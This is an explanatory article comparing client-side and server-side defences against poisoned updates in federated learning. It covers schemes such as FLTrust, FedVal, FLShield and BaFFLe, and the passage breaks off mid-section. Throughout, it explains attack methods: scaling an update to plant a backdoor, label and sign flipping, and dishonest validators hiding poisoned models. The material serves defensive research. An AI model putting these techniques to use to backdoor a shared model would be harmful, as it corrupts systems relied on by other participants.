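# Detecting Poisoned Updates in Federated Learning at the Server Instead of on Clients' Devices

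## Federated learning, poisoning and the places where a check can run

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. People's chat messages look little like Wikipedia, and their snapshots look little like the pictures on a photo-sharing site, so data on the device are more useful for training a keyboard or photo app than anything its maker could easily collect. Those data are also private.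 Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* reports that the company trains the language models of its Gboard keyboard in this way.

The arrangement that protects clients' data also prevents the server from seeing how a client produced its update. The server receives only a long list of numbers, so someone who controls a client can send a poisoned update, which is designed to damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

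### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. First, the server picks some of the eligible clients; a phone usually has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current model and a training program. Each then trains the model on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its error. The server collects and combines the updates, often without waiting for the slowest clients. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model.

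In symbols, let $w_t$ be the parameters of the model at the start of round $t$, and let $w_{t+1}^k$ be what client $k$ has after training on its $n_k$ examples. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, amounts to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the round's clients hold between them. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. If all hold the same amount, the sum is an ordinary average. The updates are long even for small models: one network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters, so each update was a vector of that many numbers.

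Federated learning has two main settings: cross-device, where the clients are phones or similar devices, and cross-silo, where they are organisations such as hospitals or banks. A defence that works in one may be useless in the other. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a current cross-silo example, a language model trained jointly by three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues.

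| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all of them |
| Repeat visits | Most clients take part once at most | The same clients return every round |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a round's clients | Few |
| Identity | The server has no client identifiers to work with | Each client has a name |

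These figures are from 2019, but Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same boundary in *Decoding FL Defenses*. The setting also matters to attackers. A malicious hospital can attack in every round and adjust between rounds, while the owner of one bad phone may get only one chance. But the server can also study the hospital's record, while it has almost no record for the phone.

### What attackers do

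An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything or to stop training from converging. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. Its best-known form is the backdoor. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird, but recognises everything else correctly. Other backdoors need no mark, and the model classifies all green cars as birds. Both kinds barely affect the result of a routine accuracy test, because green cars make up so little of the test data.

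Attackers can also choose what to tamper with. In data poisoning, they alter the training examples and then let the normal training program run. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels, say, every picture of a cat as a dog. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also counts random relabelling as label flipping, so label flipping can be untargeted as well as targeted. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the update itself. Sign flipping, for instance, multiplies an honest update by a negative number, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues consider data poisoners much weaker adversaries because they have to work through the training program, while model poisoners can send any numbers.

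A plain average is fragile because a client can send the server any update. Suppose ten clients of equal weight update a single parameter. Nine honest clients each send +1, and the tenth is an attacker who wants the parameter to move by −5. If the attacker sends −5, the average is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, which is still positive. If the attacker sends −59, the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses, one client can force the weighted average to any vector.

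To hit −5 exactly, the attacker had to know what the others would send. An attacker who doesn't know can multiply the desired change by the number of clients, send −50 and still get an average of −4.1. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of scaling to plant a backdoor through a single client in a single round.

A value of −59 among a row of ones is easy to spot, and a cap on the size of updates would reduce its effect. Attackers can respond by scaling less and spreading the attack over several clients, or by training their update to resemble honest ones, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues also did. The proof also doesn't show how much harm attackers manage in a large deployment. Khan and colleagues simulated cross-device training with the 342,477 users of a Stack Overflow dataset, 50 of them per round, and found that an untargeted attack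 had no effect even on the plain average. They attributed this to scale, because when attackers can control only a tiny share of the clients, few of their updates reach any given round. That result does not cover backdoors, which need far less influence.

### Three places for a check

A server with a large, correctly labelled test set could run each updated model on it and look for wrong answers. In federated learning, though, the server has no access to the clients' data, so Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, have clients check the models instead. The server averages the updates in small groups, sends each group's model to several clients, and gives less weight to a group when those clients report errors on their private data.

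A second option is server-side testing, where the server runs the models itself on data it holds, usually a small set gathered for the purpose. The third is server-side statistical detection, where the server treats the updates as vectors and computes distances, similarities or other statistics over them, without running a model on any data. Poisoned updates are expected to differ from honest ones on these measures. Most of the defences that Khan and colleagues classified work at the server, before the updates are combined.

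| | Client-side validation | Server-side testing | Server-side statistical detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Clients with suitable data and time to test | Test data that resemble the clients' data | The updates, singly |
| Who sees what | Validating clients see models made from other clients' updates; the server sees their reports | The server sees the models and its own test data | The server sees each client's update |
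| Relies on | Honest reports from most validators | A fair test set | Honest updates that resemble one another |

All three need an honest server. Zhao and colleagues move the testing to the clients but still explicitly assume an honest server, because it hands out the models and counts the verdicts. Google's production system for phones also relies on a trusted server, according to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*. The designs differ more in what they expose. An update can leak information about the data behind it, and according to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the server can inspect single updates only without secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only their sum. Client-side validation can expose this information to other clients too, and Zhao and colleagues add random noise so that a validator can't work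 out who took part.

Phones are best placed to run a test because they hold the data it needs, but they are also the hardest to rely on. They are numerous and slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less and only a few rounds per phone per day. Nobody can guarantee that all of them are trustworthy, either. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes malware in the firmware of phones in more than 150 countries that could download and run new code without the owner's approval. The malware was meant for advertising fraud and had nothing to do with federated learning, but an infected phone could misreport a test as easily as it could poison an update. The server is fast, always on and controlled by one operator, but it lacks the phones' data. Testing there therefore depends on whether statistics over the updates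 can make up for the missing data, and against which attacks.

### Detection, robust aggregation and their errors

Blanchard and colleagues point out that if the server knew which client was malicious, it could cancel that client's influence by setting its weight to zero. Detection methods try to identify suspects so that the server can drop their updates or bar them from later rounds. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values can't move far, so the server doesn't need to identify suspects. Such rules include the median of each parameter and the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example with ten clients, both rules return +1 whether the attacker sends −5 or −59.

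Such a rule also limits the influence of honest clients that send extreme values. Suppose one of the nine honest clients had sent −3 because its user writes in a rare language. The median would still be +1, and the model would learn nothing from that user about this parameter. Detection can in principle spare such a client if it can distinguish unusual updates from malicious ones. In a cross-silo system, it also identifies a client the operator can question. Banning phones that take part only once achieves little, so detection there mostly means discarding individual updates. Some defences fall between the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues, for example, lower the weight of suspect groups without excluding them.

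A false positive is an honest update or model that the check rejects, and a false negative is a poisoned one that it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of all honest updates that are rejected, and the false negative rate is the share of all poisoned updates that are accepted. These rates can make a check look better than it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious, and the check has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. It rejects 8 of the 10 poisoned updates and 9 of the 90 honest ones, so more than half of the updates it rejects are honest. At the same rates, that share rises when fewer clients are malicious.

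### How experiments imitate clients that differ

False positives are likeliest when honest clients are heterogeneous, meaning that their data follow different distributions (the literature says non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed"). Few researchers have a fleet of phones to study, so most take a public dataset and deal it out unevenly. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew for each client a mix of classes

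$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the mix in the dataset as a whole and $\alpha$ controls how alike the clients are. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the overall mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

In one experiment, researchers divided the CIFAR-10 training set, 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 pictures each. At the most skewed settings, federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training with all the data in one place. Differences between the clients caused this drop without any attacker. Adding part of the previous rounds' updates to each new one at the server recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 76.9%.

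*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) still calls the method common practice and uses $\alpha = 0.5$ to represent severe heterogeneity. But the same $\alpha$ can represent different degrees of heterogeneity in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's share of the data, which is one tenth in CIFAR-10, whereas the 2026 paper applies $\alpha$ to each class in full. With ten equal classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, two random examples from the same client belong to the same class 70% of the time under Hsu and colleagues' formula and 25% of the time under the newer one. If every client had the same mix of classes, the figure would be 10%.

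A Dirichlet split also varies only the mix of labels, while real users differ in handwriting, vocabulary and cameras too. Some datasets keep these differences by assigning each example to the person who produced it. Khan and colleagues still found Dirichlet splits closer to real data than the other artificial schemes they compared. Yet around half of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used data spread evenly across the clients, which is when poisoning is easiest to stop.

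## Validation on clients' devices and the problem of dishonest validators

Client-side validation tests an update by checking the model's answers, so honest updates don't need to resemble one another. An honest update trained on rare data is unlikely to be rejected, provided that some other client has similar data. Attackers also don't know the validators' data, so they can't be sure in advance that a poisoned model will pass. However, the server receives only a verdict and can't repeat the test to check whether the validator lied.

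### Testing updates in small groups

In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the server shuffles the $K$ updates of a round and averages them in groups of $u$, which gives $d = K/u$ sub-models. It sends each sub-model to $e$ randomly chosen clients from the same round, but never to a client whose update is in it. In their main set-up, 50 clients took part in a round, and the server formed ten sub-models of five updates each and sent each sub-model to three validators.

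A validator runs the sub-model on its own data and marks each class as correctly classified or not. It reports only these marks. If validators reported accuracy figures, a malicious one could claim an enormous accuracy for a poisoned sub-model and so raise its weight. The server then counts the complaints. If $r$ of the $e$ validators complain, with $r \geq 1$, it multiplies the sub-model's weight by

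$$c = \max\left(v - \frac{4v\,(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2},\ 0\right),$$

where $v$ is the weight left after a single complaint. The weight reaches zero once half of the validators complain. With three validators and $v = 0.5$, one complaint halves the weight and two remove the sub-model. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5 after averaging ten sub-models, one of which carried a backdoor. At a weight of 0.75 the attack still succeeded, while at 0.5 the backdoor worked on only about 15% of its inputs.

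Grouping updates into sub-models reduces traffic and makes scaled attacks easier to notice. An attacker who scales an update for an average over ten clients relies on nine honest updates to dilute it. In a smaller group, the update stays too large and also lowers the sub-model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In tests with a scaling factor of ten, the attacker got both a working backdoor and good accuracy on ordinary inputs only when the sub-model contained exactly ten updates. An attacker who knows the group size can scale to match it, but the poisoned sub-model is then only one of several in the final average.

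Malicious validators can protect a poisoned sub-model by staying silent. Suppose a round has 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server forms sub-models of ten updates with three validators each. A given sub-model contains exactly one poisoned update with probability

$$\frac{\binom{10}{1}\binom{90}{9}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.408.$$

Its validators come from the other 90 clients, nine of which are malicious, so all three are malicious with probability

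$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{90}{3}} = \frac{84}{117{,}480} \approx 0.0007.$$

Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.0003, the chance that a sub-model holds one poisoned update and goes only to malicious validators. Zhao and colleagues call this negligible. But with ten sub-models in every round, it happens about once in 340 rounds, and a backdoor can enter the model in a single round. The risk also rises quickly with the number of malicious clients. If 30 of the 100 clients are malicious, a sub-model with one poisoned update gets three malicious validators 3% of the time.

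It is far easier for malicious validators to complain about clean sub-models. In the original example with 10 malicious clients, a clean sub-model has at least one malicious validator 30% of the time, and a single complaint halves its weight. It has two or more 3% of the time, which is enough to remove it. The penalty that makes one honest complaint effective therefore also lets a few dishonest validators slow down training.

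### Matching validators to classes

When clients are heterogeneous, a randomly chosen validator may have no examples of the classes that matter for a sub-model. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each client send the server a new list every round, with one entry per class. The entry is 1 if the client has enough examples of the class (say, more than 100 pictures of cars) and 0 otherwise. The server then assigns the test for each class to clients that have enough examples of it, and a client with several classes can test all of them on the same downloaded sub-model.

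If few clients hold some class, the server reduces the number of sub-models to the number of clients that hold the rarest class. If four of 50 clients held that class, the server would form four groups of twelve or thirteen updates. Each poisoned update would then be combined with a larger number of updates from honest clients, which makes it harder to detect.

The lists contain no training examples, but they reveal what kind of data each client has. A hospital's list would show which diseases it often treats. The server can't verify the lists either, so a malicious client can claim to hold a rare class to become a validator for it. Suppose eight honest clients hold a class and four malicious ones claim to. A random draw of three validators is then entirely malicious in 4 of 220 cases, a probability of 0.018, which is about 25 times the 0.0007 calculated above. The scheme is easiest to corrupt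 for rare data, where testing on clients' devices should help most.

### Voting on the whole model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients test only the finished global model, which keeps the method compatible with secure aggregation. In each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen validators the new model and a history of recently accepted models. If enough validators vote to reject the new model, the server returns to the previous one.

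Each validator looks for a sudden change in the kinds of mistakes the model makes. For every class $y$, the validator computes two error rates on its own data: the share of examples that belong to $y$ but get another label, and the share that wrongly get the label $y$. It then subtracts the new model's rates from those of the previous model. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers that describe one step of training. The validator does the same for each earlier step in the history. It then measures how isolated the newest step is by comparing its distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from theirs. It votes to reject the new model if the newest step is more isolated than recent accepted steps were on average. The method can detect a backdoor because installing one usually disturbs the error rates of one or a few classes, even on data without any backdoor inputs.

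The quorum $q$, the number of votes needed to reject a model, determines how many malicious validators the system can tolerate. Let $n$ be the number of validators and $m$ the number of malicious ones. Malicious validators must not be able to reject a clean model on their own, so $m < q$. Honest validators must be able to reject a poisoned model even when every malicious validator accepts it, so $q \leq n - m$. Both conditions can hold only if $m < n/2$, which would allow up to four malicious validators among ten.

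Honest validators also make mistakes, because some of them hold too little data of the affected class. If a share $\beta$ of them fail to recognise a poisoned model, only $(1-\beta)(n-m)$ votes to reject it remain, and the conditions become

$$m < q \leq (1-\beta)(n-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m < \frac{(1-\beta)\,n}{2-\beta}.$$

For $n = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the limit is 3.33, so the system tolerates three liars. The other seven validators are honest, and if four of them recognise the poison, a quorum of four works because the three liars can't reach it. With four liars, only three of the six honest validators recognise the poison. The four liars can fill any quorum that those three can, so they could reject clean models at will.

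The formula assumes that honest validators sometimes miss poisoned models but never reject clean ones. If half of them also rejected clean models, clean and poisoned models would both get five of the ten votes for rejection, and no quorum would separate them even if every validator were honest. Andreina and colleagues took the value of 0.5 from their hardest tests, in which at least five of ten validators recognised most of the poisoned models.

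Those tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a set of handwritten characters with 3,550 clients. With a history of 20 models and a quorum of five, validators caught every poisoned model on both datasets. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on the characters. Detection depended on the history length: with 10 models, validators missed every attack on the characters, and with 30 they missed up to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the validation test on their own data. Validators caught all of these models in two of three data splits and missed 11% in the third. These percentages are rough because each run contained only a few attacks.

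Rejecting the whole model also discards the honest clients' updates. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and always send poison, a round with ten randomly chosen contributors includes at least one of them 67% of the time. Validators that made no mistakes would therefore reject two thirds of all rounds. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *FLShield* and argue that attackers could halt training. They also object that neither *BaFFLe* nor the scheme of Zhao and colleagues can detect a targeted attack that leaves overall performance intact. That is too strong, since both compare results class by class, but they would miss a backdoor that leaves every class's error rate unchanged on the validators' data.

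### Filtering the validators' reports

*FLShield* keeps the ability to reject individual updates without showing them to other clients. The server builds "representative models", each a blend of several updates. In one version it groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it builds one representative model per client,

$$E_k = w_t + (1-\tau)\,\Delta_k + \tau\,\bar{\Delta}_k ,$$

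where $\bar{\Delta}_k$ is an average of the other clients' updates that gives more weight to those pointing in a similar direction to $\Delta_k$ and none to those pointing the opposite way. Kabir and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.75, so a client's own update makes up only a quarter of the blend. They found that attempts to reconstruct training pictures from the blends gave unrecognisable images. The blending also improves the test, because a model trained by a single client does poorly on other clients' data whether it is poisoned or not. When validators tested unblended updates, the defence failed.

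Validators report the loss impact per class. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and the loss impact for class $y$ is the old global model's average loss on the validator's examples of $y$ minus the representative model's average loss on the same examples. A positive number means the representative model does better on that class than the old one. A validator uses 10 to 30 examples per class. If it has fewer than 10, it leaves the entry blank, and the server estimates the missing value from the other reports.

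Computing the measure separately for each class makes honest reports similar even when validators' data differ. In one experiment, half of each client's examples came from one main class. Two clients' reports differed by 0.0126 on average when they had the same main class and by 0.0128 when they had different ones. Because honest reports are so similar, the server can run a standard outlier detector on the reports it receives and discard the outliers.

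The server averages the remaining reports and scores each representative model by its loss impact on its worst class. Suppose a poisoned model improves the loss on nine classes by 0.02 each and worsens it on the tenth by 0.3. Its average loss impact is only −0.012, but its score is −0.3. The server then accepts the better-scoring half of the representative models and averages the client updates they represent.

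Kabir and colleagues tested *FLShield* with 40% malicious clients and two kinds of dishonest validators. The first kind used an optimisation procedure to write reports that favoured poisoned models while staying close to honest reports. The second computed honest reports and changed them as little as possible. The server rejected every poisoned update in all but one of the combinations below. The exception was the second kind of validator with grouped updates, where the server accepted 10% of the backdoored updates. The table gives the share of honest updates that the server rejected on CIFAR-10.

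| Version and attack | No lying | Optimised lies | Smallest possible lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped updates, label flipping | 9% | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Grouped updates, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| One model per client, label flipping | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| One model per client, backdoor | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

With one exception, the server rejected roughly 9% to 13% of honest updates when validators lied. It rejected nearly as many when they didn't, so the more likely cause is the rule of accepting only half of the updates. In a round with ten clients, four of them malicious, the server can accept at most five of the six honest updates. With only one malicious client, the version with one model per client would reject at least four of nine honest updates. Overall performance held up in tests with between 10% and 45% malicious clients, but a client whose updates always rank in the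 lower half would contribute nothing.

Without the outlier detector, the second kind of liar reduced the share of poisoned updates that the server rejected from 100% to 10%. The detector relies on most validators being honest and on the honest ones agreeing with one another.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that validation is the only reliable defence against poisoning. Their label-flipping results strongly support validation. After an attack that relabelled cars as trucks, the model protected by *FLShield* still recognised 81% to 84% of cars, compared with 51% without a defence and at most 57% with four rival defences that run at the server. However, three of those four rivals gave slightly better accuracy than *FLShield* against an untargeted attack, which damages the whole model, on pictures of clothing, so the clients' data added no benefit in this test.

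### When the liars have a majority

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) sends every update to reviewers drawn from the clients that did not train in that round. Each reviewer computes the loss of each updated model on its own training data, ranks the updates and counts those with suspiciously high loss. The server takes the median of these counts and, if it is three, removes the three updates that appear most often among the reviewers' worst three. If clients are heterogeneous, each reviewer tests on a sample with equal numbers of examples from each class, which is impossible for a client whose own data covers only one or two classes.

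*FedReview* kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 84.6% under an untargeted attack by 20% of the clients. The trimmed mean reached 11.3%, barely better than guessing, and training without an attack reached 87.8%. Malicious reviewers in these tests submitted false rankings. Zheng and colleagues studied only attacks meant to lower accuracy, and a well-made backdoor can work without raising the loss.

The rule for counting suspects is also strict. It flags any loss that exceeds the median by more than the typical distance from the median. If honest losses are spread evenly around the median, it flags a quarter of them in a round with no attacker. Zheng and colleagues found no harm from such rejections, and accuracy rose slightly in some tests without attacks.

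Like the other votes, this one works only if fewer than half of the reviewers are malicious, which an honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee. Zheng and colleagues calculate that with 20% malicious clients and ten reviewers, honest reviewers at least equal the malicious ones in over 99% of rounds, but that figure includes ties. Honest reviewers have a strict majority in about 97% of rounds, so roughly one round in 30 is at risk. With 40% malicious clients, the share used to test *FLShield*, at least half of the ten reviewers would be malicious in more than a third of rounds.

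Some systems are vulnerable to a single dishonest validator. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients report the global model's loss on their own data, and the server averages the reports. If the average has risen too far, the server restores an earlier model and sharply lowers the reputation of every client that took part in the previous round. One validator that reports an enormous loss could trigger this penalty against honest clients. Such a report has little effect on a median, which *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (2024) uses to combine the scores of a small committee. However, clients join that committee based on their trust scores from the previous round, so an attacker can behave well until it joins.

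Other designs try to make lying impossible or expensive. *CrowdGuard* (2022) runs the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner can't read. This keeps other clients' models confidential, but it doesn't guarantee honest votes. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), voters deposit tokens and lose them if they end up in the minority. The same rule rewards liars once they are the majority. If they make up 60% of the voters, each gains two thirds of its deposit. Losing a deposit also wouldn't deter an attacker who values a backdoor more than the tokens.

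The most direct remedy is to make verdicts checkable. In *PoCQ* (2026), a system without a central server, validators publish evidence that other participants can recompute and challenge. Because others cannot recompute a test on private data, *PoCQ* validators compare the size and direction of an update with those of other updates they hold, a statistical check that a server could also run. This also spares them extra training. An earlier voting system, *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), requires each validator to train for one pass over its own data before judging an update. In its experiments on the rejection threshold, malicious devices behaved honestly whenever they served as validators, so the effect of dishonest verdicts was not tested.

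### Detectors trained on devices and devices that screen themselves

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) also dispenses with the server and has clients train the detector. Each client trains a model on a clean public dataset and records how its gradients, the adjustments made during training, change from batch to batch. It condenses these records into 45 statistics and uses them to train an isolation forest, a method that splits data at random and flags the points that take the fewest splits to separate from the rest. Clients test one another's forests on public data and elect one forest as the "judge". Every client then applies the judge to every update, and an update needs more than half of the votes to enter the average.

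Carney and colleagues assume that malicious clients are a minority, that even these clients follow the protocol, and that nobody can alter the public dataset. They tested only label flipping, on pictures of cats and dogs, with a quarter of the clients malicious. In later stages of training, the judge detected 95% to 100% of poisoned updates. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was mostly 70% to 75%, which implies that around four in ten of the updates it flagged came from honest clients. The judge is also trained only on public data, so *FIDELIS* loses the main advantage of testing on clients' devices, which is access to their private data. A trusted server with the same public dataset could train the same judge.

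*FLIFRA*, by Anley, Genovese and colleagues, is designed for networks of sensors and household devices that learn to recognise cyberattacks. Each device runs an isolation forest over its own training data, removes the outliers and trains on what remains. The server also lowers a client's reputation when its update lies far from the median update, and ignores clients whose reputation falls too low. With the forest set to treat 5% of the data as suspect, detection exceeded 95% with fewer than 3% false alarms. At a setting of 1%, detection fell to about 85% and false alarms to below 1%.

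Self-screening can help if someone has tampered with a device's data but left its software intact, but an attacker who controls the device can switch the filter off. Anley and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the compromised devices and can upload any update, which leaves only the server's check as a defense. In their most heterogeneous tests, that check alone gave about 60% of the improvement over plain averaging that the two defenses gave together. On one of the three datasets, accuracy was 88% with plain averaging, 92% with the server's check and 95% with both.

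## Testing models at the server on data it holds

If the server runs the tests itself, dishonest validators are no longer a problem, but the server needs its own test data. Researchers have tried small hand-labelled datasets, public datasets, synthetic records and random noise. The main risk is that these data differ from the clients' data.

### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a "root dataset" of about 100 examples that no attacker has touched. In each round, the server trains the current model on these examples just as a client would, which produces an update $\Delta_0$. It then compares the direction of each client's update with the direction of $\Delta_0$. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values become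 zero, and the result is the client's trust score:

$$T_k = \max\left(\frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|},\ 0\right),$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product and $\|\cdot\|$ the length of a vector. Finally, the server rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k .$$

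Multiplying a poisoned update by 100 has no effect, because the server scales it back down. An update that points away from the server's own update, $\Delta_0$, gets no weight. Suppose nine honest clients each have a trust score of 0.6 and an attacker has 0.1. The attacker then has 0.1/5.5, or about 2%, of the total weight. A malicious client can gain weight by turning its update closer to the direction of $\Delta_0$, but then more of its update helps the training. The combined update can never be longer than $\Delta_0$ or point against it, however many clients are malicious.

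Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that any number of attackers can do. The proof assumes that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, whereas the loss of a neural network usually has many.

In the *FLTrust* experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious unless stated otherwise. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the error rate was 18% for *FLTrust* and 16% for plain averaging. Under attack, *FLTrust*'s error rate was at most 20%, even when an attacker with full knowledge of the system had optimised the attack against it. A scaled backdoor worked on 2% of its inputs under *FLTrust* and on 96% under both the median and the trimmed mean. Against the optimised attack, *FLTrust* withstood 40% malicious clients on all six datasets and 60% on three of them. The clients' data was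 still essential, because a model trained only on the root dataset misread 21% of handwritten digits, compared with 5% for *FLTrust*.

These conditions were favourable because every client took part in every round and sent the result of a single training step, which left little room for honest updates to diverge.

*FLTrust* is partly a statistical method, since the server compares vectors and never runs a client's model. In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) see a weakness in using cosine similarity for this comparison, because it reduces a whole update to one number. They point to attacks that evade such defences by concentrating on a few important parameters.

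### Scoring models by their performance

*FedVal* measures what each client's model can do. The server runs the model on a small labelled dataset and records its loss separately for each class. Let $L_{k,y}$ be the loss of client $k$'s model on class $y$, $\bar L_y$ the average of these losses over the round's clients, $\bar L$ the average over all classes and $M_y$ the typical deviation of losses on class $y$ from their average. The client's score is

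$$S_k = \sum_y \left[\max\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_y}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_y - L_{k,y})}{M_y} + C s_1\right].$$

The fraction on the right raises the score of a model that does better than average on a class and lowers the score of one that does worse. The constant $C s_1$ gives an average client a positive score, and Valadi and colleagues set $C$ to 3. On most classes, a model therefore scores zero if its loss is three typical deviations above the average, and below zero if its loss is higher still. The first factor gives more weight to classes on which the round's models do badly. If a class has twice the overall average loss and $s_2 = 3$, points gained or lost on it count eight times as much. The server adjusts $s_2$ every round by trying five values and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss on its dataset. It then averages the updates with the scores as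 weights.

This scoring helps honest clients that hold rare data. In one experiment without attackers, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Most other methods produced models with near-zero accuracy on those classes, but *FedVal* learned them because it gave more weight to the minority of clients that had examples. On handwritten characters, it reached 53% accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest group, compared with 32% for plain averaging.

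*FedVal* also needs no honest majority, and training still converged when 80% of the clients were malicious. With one example per class, the server stopped an untargeted attack, and with 75 examples in total it stopped a targeted one. Comparing only each model's overall accuracy with the average is simpler but less sensitive. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022), a server using this test missed 16 of 32 poisoned updates from two malicious clients, which had given random labels to more than a third of their pictures.

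The targeted attack on *FedVal* relabelled horses as deer. Valadi and colleagues call this a backdoor, but any ordinary picture of a horse can reveal it, unlike a backdoor that responds only to a secret mark.

Attackers could also target the averages in the formula. One malicious client could send a model with an enormous loss, so that milder poison from its accomplices would look normal by comparison. Valadi and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because they say the loss there is limited. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no upper limit unless the software sets one.

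### Looking at activations

Two other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a given input. A poisoned model may process inputs differently even when its answers look normal.

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022), the server trains a reference model on part of a public dataset. For each example, it records the input, the activations of the last convolutional layer and the model's output. It then uses these records to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of normal data without seeing any abnormal data. To check a client, the server loads the client's parameters into the same network and runs it on the rest of the public data. The support vector machine labels each resulting record as normal or abnormal.

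The server rejects the client's update if the share of abnormal records exceeds

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}|,$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the shares for the reference model itself, on the public data it was trained on and on the rest, and $\alpha$ is 1. For a task that recognises activities such as walking from sensor data, $P$ was 30%. Honest clients had between 10% and 24% abnormal records, and the attacker had between 81% and 100%. The gap was smaller for heartbeat recordings, where $P$ was 25%. One honest client reached 22%, and an attacker who swapped the labels of two classes had 48%.

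The experiments used only three clients, one of them malicious, and crude attacks such as reversing the sign of every parameter or setting all parameters to the same value. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold will miss small amounts of poison and that several attackers could combine such amounts. Their shared model reached its best accuracy after one round, so the experiments do not show whether the detector would accept half-trained models from honest clients early in a longer run.

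Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, avoid the need for test data. In each round, the server generates 100 inputs of random noise, feeds them to every client's model and averages the activations of each neuron. It does the same with the current shared model and trains an autoencoder on the result. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and it does this badly for inputs unlike those it was trained on. The server rejects clients whose activations have a reconstruction error above

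$$\tau = \bar e + \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\bar e$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the round's errors. (One formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, which would keep exactly the suspicious updates.)

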